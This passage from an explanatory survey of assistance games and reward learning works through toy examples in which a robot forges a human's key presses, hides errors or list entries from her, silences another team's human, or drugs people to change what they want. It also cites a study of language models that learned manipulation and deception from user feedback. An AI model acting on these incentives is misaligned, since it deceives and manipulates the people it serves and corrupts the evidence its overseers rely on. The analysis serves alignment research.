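The argument depends heavily on the third assumption, which can fail. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a model containing planet Earth and a computer that runs the game, so the program would never test the second. An agent that already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers for its work can add the proximal model with little extra complexity. One interviewer asks whether designers could show the agent the sheet of paper during training and use a button to mark those rewards as false. Cohen answers that the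 proximal model would survive in a longer form, as "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button". Enough such exceptions might make the model so complicated that the agent ignores it, and Cohen would like people to investigate this. The fourth assumption fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, since a test would use up much of the time in which it could earn them.

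The same ambiguity affects inverse reinforcement learning. One explanation of the recorded human actions is that they were meant to bring about good things for the person, but they also reliably entered human-like actions into the machine. An agent that took this second effect to be their purpose would seize the machine to ensure that such actions continued to be entered. Cohen adds, however, that the agent may find this proximal model less plausible from the start than its counterpart in the reward case.

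The caveat matters a good deal for assistance games because the robot in them receives no reward. A reward-driven agent can settle the question with the sheet of paper because its algorithm uses the camera's number. When a robot in an assistance game presses a key itself, it receives nothing that would confirm the proximal model and can only watch how the human reacts. If she pushes the tea away, this counts against "she wants me to follow the record", but not against "she wants me to follow the record unless she complains". The argument therefore gives the robot less reason to adopt the wrong goal than it gives a reward-driven agent, though it still shows why observation may never rule that goal out.

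### Bridges and things that people labelled as bridges

Demski describes a similar ambiguity that doesn't involve reward. Suppose designers want a system to build bridges and show it many examples of bridge-building and of other things. If it learns to recognize success from camera images, it can succeed by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. Demski's second design first learns a physical model of the world, optimizing only for accurate prediction, and then learns to classify states of that model. It can reject the video plan because that plan doesn't build a bridge.

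But the physical model also contains the people who labelled the examples. "Bridge" could mean "a situation that people labelled as a bridge when they trained this system", and that meaning fits the data at least as well as the intended one. If the labellers made mistakes, it fits better. Say that 2 labels out of 100 are wrong. The intended meaning has to treat them as errors, and with an error rate of 2% it gives the whole set of labels a probability of

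0.02² × 0.98⁹⁸ ≈ 1/18,000.

Under the unintended meaning, each label comes straight from the model, so the set has a probability of 1. A system that began with even odds would end up favouring the unintended meaning by 18,000 to one.

More negative examples would help against the video but not here, because the designers would have to label the same example as both positive and negative to teach the system that something people labelled as a bridge is not a bridge. Demski suggests asking people to classify made-up cases in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything, so that a bridge is a bridge only in the intended sense. The system would then have to explain its hypotheses in terms that people understand, which is also a hard problem. A commenter hoped that a better theory of reference might solve the problem with the original examples. Demski shared the intuition but thought that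 such failures require a change in how the system gets its feedback.

### When it pays to press the key

The drink robot can face the same ambiguity. Suppose it gives even credence to two goals, "serve what is wanted" and "serve what the key record says". The human still presses the right key 90% of the time. If the robot waits for her and pours the drink she indicates, it meets the first goal with probability 0.9 and the second for certain. Waiting is therefore worth

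0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95,

minus whatever the wait costs. If the robot presses a key itself and pours that drink, it has an even chance of meeting the first goal and again meets the second for certain:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

So tampering pays once waiting costs more than 0.2.

A robot that was certain of the first goal would wait until the cost reached 0.4, and even then it would have no reason to touch the keyboard. In general, if the robot gives the record goal a probability of q, waiting beats tampering by 0.4 × (1 − q) before subtracting the cost. As q rises, the robot therefore stops waiting at a lower cost.

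The robot can also have a reason to tamper when waiting is free. In the earlier case, it starts out 95% sure that she wants tea and still puts tea at 68% after she presses C. If it pours coffee, matching the record, it expects 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.66. If it first presses T, so that the last entry is for tea, and then pours tea, it expects 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.84. A robot with only the first goal would also pour tea, but it would leave her C as the last entry, so someone checking the record could see that it had overruled her.

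Designers can discourage tampering by penalizing it. For a robot that has decided not to wait, forging a press adds q to its expected reward. If q is 0.01, a penalty of 0.02 for touching the keys is enough to stop it, but if q is 0.5, the penalty would have to exceed 0.5.

### Whether trained agents seek reward

Alex Turner objects to this way of thinking. As Hear This Idea recounts, Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* warns against assuming that an agent trained with reward will want reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward, much as a breeder selects dogs that are good at tricks. The dogs don't need to know about the breeding. In an exchange with Demski, Turner applied this to both wireheading problems. Turner argued that designers should work out which rewards, at which times, will give an agent good values, and that skilful training on human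 feedback can do this without a philosophical solution.

Demski agreed that seeking control of reward is not part of the definition of an agent. Demski's concern was that no feedback can count against a model that makes this mistake, because a model that tracks the actual source of the feedback will predict it at least as well as any rival of similar competence. Training therefore cannot favour the rival. Turner answered that timing could matter, since later rewards might hardly change an agent that came to value diamonds before it knew anything about its training. Demski disagreed, with low confidence, because in deep networks all the hypotheses seem to be present from the beginning and the order of the evidence matters little. Turner thought this argument ruled out too much, since an agent that valued diamonds could learn about its training and then set its learning rate to zero.

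Cohen also replies that an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games must find out what counts as success in each one. It therefore has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation whether or not anyone calls it reward.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to get good feedback through manipulation and deception. This fits both Turner's account and Demski's, because training could have strengthened these habits without giving the models any desire for approval. But it does count against relying on user feedback to instil good values, and deception is just as bad for the user whether or not the model wants her approval.

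For assistance games, Turner's objection matters most when developers train a system and hope it will behave like the robot in the model. A robot that computes its policy from the definition of the game maximizes expected reward by construction. If its hypotheses about θ include the key record, it will forge entries whenever doing so yields a higher expected reward.

### Controlling what the human sees

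A robot can also shape the evidence before the human produces it by changing what she sees, as the builder did by hiding the flaws in a house. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, by Scott Emmons, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, examines whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goal would ever have a reason to interfere with what she sees.

A partially observable assistance game adds to the CIRL tuple a set of possible observations for each player and a rule O, which gives the probability of each pair of observations given the new state and both players' actions. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the state, for instance by deleting part of the first. An assistant's action is observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the state and the immediate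 reward but give the human a more informative observation.

In one example, an assistant tries to install the software package CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, she expects −0.5 from running it, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked and expects 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work showing that training on human feedback can reward a system for hiding error messages. They prove that if the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair of policies always avoids interfering actions.

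When the assistant has private information, it may need to interfere with what the human sees in order to act optimally. Suppose the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which of them work with her other software. It cannot send her a message, but it can remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that whichever one she picks will work. Each removal counts as an interfering action because it leaves her with less information about what is available. The paper proves that in some games every optimal pair of policies includes such actions, even though the human takes what she sees at face value.

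This seems to contradict the standard result that more information never makes a single decision-maker's best decision worse. The apparent conflict arises because the definition considers one action at a time. If the human knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the shorter list which versions are compatible, which she could not learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes if some other policy has the same effects on state and reward but gives the human more information once she takes the assistant's strategy into account. Under this definition, every game has an optimal pair of policies without interference. An unlimited, free channel from the assistant to the human also removes the need for interfering actions, although real messages take time to read and people can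 misunderstand them.

In a case closer to tampering with evidence, a human chooses between two computers in a cluster. She cares a great deal whether a machine is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary ones (CPUs), and a little about the brand of CPU. Both available machines use CPUs, so her choice will reveal only which brand she prefers. The assistant will later have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her. It can make one of the current machines look like a GPU machine and see which she picks. If she takes the option she likes best, this is the assistant's best response. She could instead signal "GPU" by picking the first machine, but only if she and the assistant had agreed on that code. If they can communicate freely in both directions, the assistant doesn't need to disguise a machine.

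### People who make mistakes

The assistant also has a reason to interfere when the human makes mistakes, even if neither player has private information. Emmons and colleagues use a Boltzmann-rational human, who follows the exponential rule from earlier sections and so errs more often when her options are close in value. She chooses between two flags for a command. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which flag is better. After reading the summary, she values the better flag at 4, the average of 1 and 7.

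With β = 1, she picks the better flag 98.2% of the time after the summary, which is worth 4 × 0.982 = 3.93. After the manual, she picks it 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7. On average this gives

0.5 × 1 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 7 × 0.999 = 3.86.

The assistant therefore does slightly better by withholding the exact values. The paper proves that for every positive β, there is a game in which the best assistant interferes with such a human, whether one defines interference by actions or by policies.

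The paper appeals to the intuition that people misread long manuals, but its formula does not include length. The summary does better because it replaces one close decision and one easy decision with two fairly easy ones. The paper leaves testing whether real people behave this way to future work. An assistant that used the exponential rule for a careful reader would withhold information from her for no benefit.

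Emmons and colleagues ran an experiment to measure how much an assistant should hide from a human. Each of five products has two qualities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees the first quality of every product. The assistant sees the second quality of some products and can hide products from her. She then chooses by the exponential rule among the products she can see. A policy that hides a fixed number of products does best by hiding those with the lowest second quality, counting any second quality the assistant can't see as 0.5. They ran 30,000 simulated trials for each setting, with β between 0.01 and 100.

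The two extremes of β have exact answers. The table gives the average value of the chosen product when the assistant sees two of the second qualities.

| Products hidden | She chooses at random | She always picks the best first quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If a person chooses at random, the assistant should hide every product except the one it rates highest, which amounts to choosing for her. If she chooses well, it should hide only one product and let her choose from the rest, because each further removal loses information that only she has. The simulations show the same trade-off. They also show that an assistant should hide nothing if it has no private observations, and should hide more as it has more of them, up to a point.

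Some interference is therefore optimal and harmless, because it gives the human information she could not otherwise get or spares her a likely mistake. If she knows the assistant's policy, her beliefs also stay calibrated: events she considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. This is why Emmons and colleagues call it interference rather than deception. The homeowner's case was different because she trusted the builder without knowing the builder's policy.

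These results depend on the assistant being right about what it hides. If it wrongly believes that a CUDA version is incompatible and removes it from the list, the human cannot choose that version or show that she wanted it, so her choice cannot correct the assistant's error. An observer who sees only the shortened list also cannot tell a helpful assistant from a harmful one. The paper suggests that assistants should disclose when they interfere and let users override them.

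### Tampering with another robot's evidence

In the examples so far, a single robot affects the evidence it will use itself. Ward considers two teams, each with a human and a robot, and shows that a robot can gain by corrupting the evidence of the other team's robot. In Ward's example, the teams make two types of vaccine. The rewards and the robots' options are the same as in the paperclip game, so a dose of type one is worth θ and a dose of type two is worth 1 − θ. However, each team has its own θ and also values the doses the other team makes. The humans say which type they prefer before the robots act.

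Suppose the first team has θ = 0.8, so it strongly prefers type one, and the second team's human prefers type two. If she says so, her robot makes 90 of type two, which are worth 0.2 × 90 = 18 to the first team. If she says nothing, her robot considers both preferences equally likely and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to the first team. The first team's robot gains 32 by silencing her. In Ward's example, this robot threatens to destroy all the vaccines, and her best policy is to give in and provide no truthful feedback. In a second version, it poisons her so that she provides no feedback at all.

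Her own robot may have done nothing wrong, and its assumptions may have been correct until the other robot intervened. Ward notes that even without any manipulation, her robot learns less from what she says if it can't tell whether someone is manipulating her.

Ward's proposed remedy is a "shared value prior", under which each robot assumes that all humans want similar things. What the other team's human says is then evidence about the robot's own goal, and a robot that silences her loses that evidence. In the vaccine game, the two teams' values of θ must differ by less than 1/18. If the humans then name different types, the two values lie on opposite sides of 1/2, each within 1/18 of it. Each team's preferred type is therefore worth less than 5/9 per dose to that team, and 90 doses of it are worth less than 50. Each robot does better with 50 doses of each type, but it can learn this only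 if it lets the other team's human speak.

The remedy's assumption may be false, as it is for a team with θ = 0.8 facing one that prefers type two. A robot might also interrogate the other human for as much information as possible. Rohin Shah objected that the protection is temporary at best, because a robot that has learned all it can about its own goal gains nothing more from listening and can begin to manipulate. Ward accepted the point and was unsure whether to endorse the prior, but suggested that robots might stay uncertain longer if they modelled people's preferences as changing.

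## Values the robot can change

A robot that can forge the human's key presses may also be able to change what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rule this out in CIRL by keeping θ static and leaving it out of the dynamics T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R).

A real person's wishes depend on her brain, which drugs, persuasion and habit can alter. As *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* points out, she and the robot live in the same physical universe, so nothing fundamental stops the robot from modifying her. If designers define "the human" by a neural network that recognizes people in images, the robot could drug or replace her in ways that no image would reveal. To cover such cases in an assistance game, designers have to decide which of her wishes count after they have changed.

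### Coffee, tea and a pill

Suppose the human likes coffee and the robot knows it. The drink she likes is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. Making coffee costs 0.5 and making tea costs nothing. The robot also has a pill that costs 0.1 and makes her like tea instead of coffee.

| Plan | Score by the wish she starts with | Score by the wish she has when she drinks |
|---|---|---|
| pour coffee | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
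| pour tea | 0 | 0 |
| give her the pill, pour tea | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |

A robot that keeps θ at its initial value pours coffee, while one that treats θ as part of the state and scores each drink by what the human wants at the time gives her the pill. If the pill's effect is permanent, the advantage of giving it grows every day. Thirty mornings of coffee are worth 15, while one pill and thirty mornings of tea are worth 29.9, so the robot would give her the pill even if doing so lowered the total by almost 15.

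Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this in general with dynamics T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so the AI's action can change θ. In their example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later one at 100. If the AI scores each exposure by Bob's wishes at the time, converting him gives a higher total score from the third step on. They also prove that, in models with two possible values of θ and a one-way change between them, the best policy over a long enough period is to change the person if the changed person can give the AI a higher average reward than the unchanged one.

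Demski and Garrabrant make the same point with a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. In their example, Dewey's observation-utility agent has no reason to tamper with its own scoring function. But if that function rewards giving people whatever they want at the time, and the agent has correctly located those wants in people's brains, it can make its job easier by handing out the drug. The example would apply to CIRL if designers let θ change and let the reward follow it, but in CIRL as defined, the reward depends on the θ drawn at the start.

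### Holding θ still

Keeping θ at its first value gives the robot no reason to use the pill, but the robot then misreads a person whose tastes change for reasons of her own. Suppose she orders coffee for thirty mornings, hitting the right key 90% of the time, and then stops liking coffee. The robot has seen about 27 C's and 3 T's. Since it assumes that a single unchanging θ explains all her presses, each new T cancels one old C. It takes about thirty more mornings for the odds to return to even, and the robot pours coffee for nearly all of that time.

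A small change to the model fixes this. If the robot assumes a 1% chance each morning that her taste has switched by itself, two T's in a row are enough to make it more likely that she wants tea. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study similar preferences, which vary from round to round but which neither player can influence. A robot can therefore follow changes it has no part in without gaining any reason to cause them.

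The difficulty returns when the robot's model also includes the pill, because the designers then have to specify whether the reward depends on what the human wanted before the pill or what she wants after it. If it depends on her earlier wish, the robot may know that she now wants tea and still pour coffee.

The robot may also have a reason to stop her from changing her preferences. Suppose the reward counts only drinks that she finishes, and her sister is coming to persuade her to switch to tea. After switching, she would pour the robot's coffee down the sink. If the robot can cancel the visit for a penalty of 0.1, it keeps earning 0.5 a morning and ends up with 14.9 after thirty mornings instead of nothing. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

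A fixed θ can even give the robot a reason to change someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would dislike being one. An assistant that judges outcomes by his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

### Forced heroin

A robot that treats the human's wishes as already fixed may still drug her if it misinterprets her later behaviour. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* gives an example in which the robot can begin by manipulating the human, for instance with a trick, a drug, brain surgery or propaganda. From then on, she pursues one reward if the robot manipulated her and a different one if it didn't. CIRL allows this because her policy may depend on the robot's past actions. The robot can predict her behaviour in both cases, but it has to infer what θ that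 behaviour expresses.

The robot could treat the human's behaviour after the manipulation as irrational. It would then have to know which of its own actions are manipulative, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that it cannot learn this from her behaviour alone. Or it could attribute a compound wish to her, such as "coffee, unless I have had the pill, in which case tea". A CIRL reward depends only on the current state and actions, but designers could let it depend on the whole history. Formally, the robot would then just be learning a fact about her, although in practice its first action would decide which half of the compound wish she pursued.

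The essay also considers rescaling the two halves of the wish so that neither offers the robot more reward. This would remove the robot's incentive to manipulate her, but the robot would first have to recognize that the wish combines two others. A preference for simple explanations may not help, because after a forced injection of heroin, it is much simpler to model someone as a device for stimulating opioid receptors than as the actual person.

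*Heroin model* puts numbers on this case. An AI can either force heroin on a human or leave her alone. She then does one of five things, ranging from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. In fact, she will seek it desperately if the AI has forced it on her, and avoid it moderately if not. The AI assumes that she acts rationally and that her wishes are a historical fact. At first it is about 90% sure that she dislikes heroin, with equal chances that she dislikes it strongly or mildly. By the model's figures, leaving her alone is worth more than

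0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15,

so the AI leaves her alone.

Now suppose that before acting, the AI learns how people behave, including how she would react in each case. If the AI assumes she is rational, her reactions can only mean that she strongly wants heroin if the AI forces it on her and mildly wants to avoid it otherwise. Forcing heroin on her is then worth 2 and leaving her alone is worth 1, so the AI forces it on her, and its better predictions have made its behaviour worse. With a correct model, in which heroin overrides what she wanted before, the AI would learn nothing about her wishes from her craving, just as the builder learned nothing about them from her approval of a house with hidden flaws.

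A commenter objected that the comparison between 2 and 1 is arbitrary. The human cannot control whether the AI forces heroin on her, so her behaviour fits equally well with a reward function that subtracts 1,000 whenever it does. Forcing heroin is then worth −998, and the AI leaves her alone. The AI's prior determines which of the two reward functions it adopts. The objection is correct, so a fixed θ combined with a wrong human model can lead to forced heroin but does not guarantee it.

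The commenter suggested checking whether the human tries to cause the event or prevent it. Someone who hides the syringes shows that she prefers the outcome without heroin. In the model she has no chance to do this, but real people often have one. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* mentions a similar possibility and adds that the human would have to know how the robot might manipulate her and be able to communicate what she thinks of the manipulation.

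The same page's doubt about whether CIRL can represent manipulation applies to the pill too. The human's inner state is not part of s, so the game contains nothing for a mind-altering pill to act on. To represent the pill, designers would have to add a human state hidden from the robot, and dynamics that can affect it. One commenter considered this a minor failing, and asked how anyone could expect an AI to know what a person wants if she cannot work it out herself. Adding a variable is easy, and Carroll and colleagues' dynamics already let actions change θ. But they argue that even with θ in the state, someone still has to decide which value of θ to use to evaluate the outcome.

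### Rules against steering what the robot learns

Another approach lets the robot learn its goal but forbids it to steer the learning. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows why the ban is needed, using an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent assigns equal probability to cake and death being the right goal. It can ask which is right, and it already knows that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. It doesn't ask, because by staying undecided it can cause three deaths for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

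This agent knows what it would come to believe but does not believe it yet, like the robot that expected optimal play from the woman with circular preferences. That robot violated a condition that Armstrong extends to beliefs about what is right, requiring that no action shift them on average.

This rule can still leave the agent with a reason to avoid information. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether cakes or deaths are easier to produce, but will find out before it acts. It will then make three of whichever is easier, and expects to score 1.5. If someone told it that the right option is the harder one, it would make only one of that option and score 1. It would therefore rather not hear this, even though its odds between cake and death would stay even on average. To prevent this, Armstrong requires the rule to hold conditional on every fact, such as that cakes are easier to make.

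*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process "riggable" if the agent's choices affect, on average, which reward function it ends up with. In the paper's example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent. A child who learns to want banking will get a reward of 10, and one who learns to want medicine will get 1. If the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask. It asks the mother even if doing so lowers its reward by 1 under either goal, because it still gets 9 instead of 1.

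An agent can sometimes manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and before the toss the agent can arrange to be rewarded if its opponent wins. "White wins" and "black wins" each still have a 50% chance of becoming its goal, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent makes this arrangement, it only has to lose, which is much easier than winning.

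Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, calling a process "uninfluenceable" if facts about the environment determine the goal and the agent only discovers those facts. CIRL formally meets this condition because θ is drawn at the start. So does the AI in *Heroin model*, because it treats the human's wishes as a historical fact. The condition therefore protects people only if the robot also interprets the evidence correctly.

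Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by tying the goal to what would have happened without the agent. For example, an agent that has to maximize whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time can write the message itself. Writing it gains the agent nothing if its goal is instead the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. Armstrong and colleagues tested this kind of repair in a small grid world based on the career example. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary learner avoided asking and went for the banker's money. It valued this at 4.9 but scored −0.1 by the correct goal. The repaired learner went straight for the doctor's stethoscope and scored 0.9.

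In the kitchen, such a robot would serve whatever the human would have ordered if the robot had stayed switched off. It gains nothing from giving her the pill, and it can still switch to tea if her sister persuades her to prefer it. But it cannot adapt to anything she learns from the robot. Suppose it warns her that coffee interferes with her new medicine, and she asks for tea. The robot must still pour coffee, because she would have ordered coffee without the warning.

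Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". This is a difficulty for assistance games because designers want the robot to keep learning from a person, and to accept her corrections, while it works.

### Ignoring the route through her wishes

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the reward function but change which effects on reward the agent counts. They call a part of the world, such as a person's preferences, "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and an agent could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. The agent maximizes only those effects of its actions on reward that do not pass through the delicate part. To do this, it scores each plan as if the person's preferences would stay as they are now, or would develop as they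 would under some default behaviour.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 and the short way is worth 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent that scores its plans as if the person will stay on the path gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

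The method handles the pill better than either column of the table does. The robot scores each plan as if the human's present taste will last, so the pill with tea scores −0.1 and the robot pours coffee. If she later stops liking coffee on her own, the robot's next calculation starts from her new taste and it pours tea. But the robot has to predict how her tastes would develop without its influence. Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot measure an effect along only some causal paths, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

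A robot with no reason to change the human may still change her by accident. For the method to be safe, the delicate part must also be "stable", meaning that an agent with no reason to influence it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated article recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. It slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy but did not stop the drift, because accurate recommendations keep showing people more of what they already like. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

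They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, since people already face many influences on them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) provide some recent evidence about values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, they asked 200 US adults to write advice on three real dilemmas and to fill in a values questionnaire each time. Before writing about the second dilemma, some participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The others read a fixed text based on the output of the same three models. The prompt named no values and told the models not to recommend a decision.

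People who had chatted with the AI then prioritized personal values over social ones more than people who had only read. The differences ranged from 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations and came mainly from values in the questionnaire's self-enhancement group. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences had shrunk to near zero. People's opinions of the model did not predict how far they shifted.

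The study measured people's reports of their values, which a robot would also use as evidence. A robot that treated the answers after the chat as evidence of a static θ would also have been measuring its own influence. The rapid return suggests that the chats changed what people were thinking about at the time more than their lasting preferences, which is some evidence that values are stable. Deliberate influence may last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgments changed those judgments for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

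### Which values are the original ones

All these repairs need a baseline, such as the values a person has at the start, those she has now, or those she would have had without the robot. Two of Wentworth's cases show that her original values are not a neutral baseline.

People want different things when they are drunk, and they often drink to lower their inhibitions. Suppose a woman has a few drinks before a party so that she will feel like dancing. A robot designed to ignore what people say when they are drunk might turn the music off because she did not want to dance at six o'clock, but this would also overrule the choice she made while sober. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* adds that she may bow to social pressure the next day, earnestly regret the evening, and do the same again the following weekend.

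The other case is value drift. People's values change between childhood, middle age and old age, and even when they get hungry, so which values count as "original" depends on when someone switched the robot on. Wentworth asks how a friendly AI should treat a commitment made under someone's old values that now forces her to do what she no longer wants. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. Her original values favour refusing, but she has to live with the refusal now, when she is hungry and wants the food.

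The human in the kitchen might also want her tastes to change. Suppose coffee has begun to keep her awake, and she asks for the pill. A robot that scores drinks by her original taste refuses, since the pill with tea still scores −0.1. A robot that scores them by her current taste gives her the pill, but it would have done so without being asked. Neither score depends on her request. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own model, in which a reward function cannot directly evaluate a change from one set of wishes to another.

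Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI that can change people's wishes, and find that each either risks undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious. Scoring by a person's final wishes gives the AI even more freedom to manipulate her than scoring by her current ones, because her earlier objections no longer count. Looking only one step ahead fails when influence brings an immediate reward, as with clickbait. Using the wishes she would have had without the AI rules out help that would improve them, and forbidding any departure from their natural course often leaves the AI with nothing it may do. Giving one set of wishes priority works only if that set is chosen well. The most cautious proposal lets the AI act only if every version of the person that could come about would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. In the pill example, inaction scores 0 by either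 taste. Coffee scores −0.5 by the taste she would have after the pill, and the pill with tea scores −0.1 by the taste she has now. Only plain tea passes among the three plans in the table, so the woman gets tea although she likes coffee, because a pill exists that would make her like tea.

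## When human and robot divide the world into different things

The pill example assumed that the human and the robot agree on what counts as tea. CIRL always assumes this, because the reward R(s, a; θ) and the robot's plans use the same list of states, S.

If the two players had different lists, S^H for her and S^R for the robot, her reward would apply only to states in S^H. To use it, the robot would need a map φ that turns its own states into hers:

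reward of s = R(φ(s), a; θ), for any s in S^R.

In CIRL, the two lists are identical, so φ is trivial. In a real kitchen, somebody has to find φ, and some things people want may have no counterpart in the robot's list.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth sets out the difficulty for an idealized human. She has a causal model of the world, M, which is a network of variables X with arrows running from causes to effects. She chooses the action a that maximizes

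E[u(X) | do(a), M],

the utility she expects if she makes a happen. Few of the variables in X are things she observes. Her eyes register light, and from the light she infers trees, cars and other people. These are latent variables, which a model uses to explain observations. Her utility u depends mostly on latent variables, and on their true values rather than her estimates. She wants other people to be happy, which is different from wanting them to look happy to her.

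Wentworth assumes a complete Cartesian split for this human, so the cat, the forged key press and the pill are not relevant here. The problem would arise even for Alexei, who sits outside his game with a perfect controller. Solving the other embedded-agency problems would therefore not solve this one.

To maximize u, a robot has to know which things in the world, or which variables in its own model, correspond to the variables in the human's model. It also needs an account of what "correspond" means. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because latent variables feel like pointers to real things to the person who has them, although some point to nothing. Suppose she wants ghosts to be happy, and merely believing that they are would not satisfy her. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what the robot should do for her.

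The robot could plan with the human's model, which contains ghosts and so lets it evaluate u, but it would then make bad predictions wherever she is wrong about the world. If it plans with its own model, it predicts well but can't evaluate u, which depends on a variable that its model doesn't contain. The helper of the toddler who wants the moon is in a similar position. Building the robot a better model wouldn't solve this, because the problem comes from the human's model, which designers don't choose.

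The robot might try asking her. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. Some of these worlds include a genocide in an obscure country. Most pictures of those worlds don't show it, so she ranks those worlds about as high as peaceful ones. Occasionally a news photograph shows a mass grave, and she ranks that world low. The AI concludes that she dislikes seeing mass graves in the news, which it can prevent by keeping the killings secret. Because her rankings reflect her estimates of the worlds, the AI optimizes those estimates rather than the worlds themselves.

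Having the human rank the AI's actions instead of the pictures doesn't solve the problem. She would have to foresee what each action leads to, and her model of the world may be unable to represent it. A person from before modern science, for example, could not have ranked plans that involved genetic engineering.

Her behaviour also leaves part of u undetermined, even if she is perfectly rational. It shows only how her expected utility varies with things she can affect. If u also contains a term for the happiness of a stranger she will never influence, all her choices stay the same. The robot may well be able to influence the stranger, but it cannot learn from her choices whether she would mind. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem depends on not knowing how a person's choices relate to her wishes, whereas here the robot cannot recover u even though it knows that she chooses perfectly.

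Wentworth thinks some latent variables are more like trees than ghosts. Trees occur in many places, and examining one tree gives information about others. An AI with a radically different model of the world could still find that pattern, because it helps with prediction. The practical questions are which of a person's concepts are like trees and how a robot can find what those concepts refer to.

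### Tea leaves and other leaves

Concepts more ordinary than ghosts can also cause trouble. Suppose the human has always asked for "tea", and two different properties each correctly separate the drinks she has accepted as tea from those she has refused.

| Drink | Contains tea leaf | Is a hot infusion of leaves |
|---|---|---|
| black tea | yes | yes |
| green tea | yes | yes |
| coffee | no | no |
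| hot chocolate | no | no |
| rooibos (not yet served) | no | yes |

One day the tea tin is empty and there is rooibos in the cupboard. Rooibos comes from the leaves of a South African shrub, not from the tea plant. Until someone serves it, both properties predict the same key presses, so observing more mornings does not change the odds between them, just as the labelled examples could not distinguish two meanings of "bridge".

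If the robot's model contains both properties, this is ordinary uncertainty about θ, which assistance games handle well. Say the robot considers the two meanings equally likely. Serving rooibos is then worth 0.5. Going out to buy tea costs 0.3 and is certain to satisfy her, so it is worth 0.7. Asking her first costs 0.1, and after her answer the robot either serves rooibos or goes to the shop:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.75.

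So it asks.

Now suppose the robot's states record only whether a drink is a hot infusion of leaves. Tea and rooibos are then the same state. No value of θ can reward one and not the other, so the robot has no reason to ask which one the human wants, and it serves rooibos with full confidence.

The distinction may also be missing from the human's model. If she has never heard of rooibos, she has never had to decide whether "tea" includes it. The robot can ask, but she has no answer ready. She may form one after tasting a cup, and her answer might be different if that cup is badly brewed. CIRL would require θ to contain her answer before the first move.

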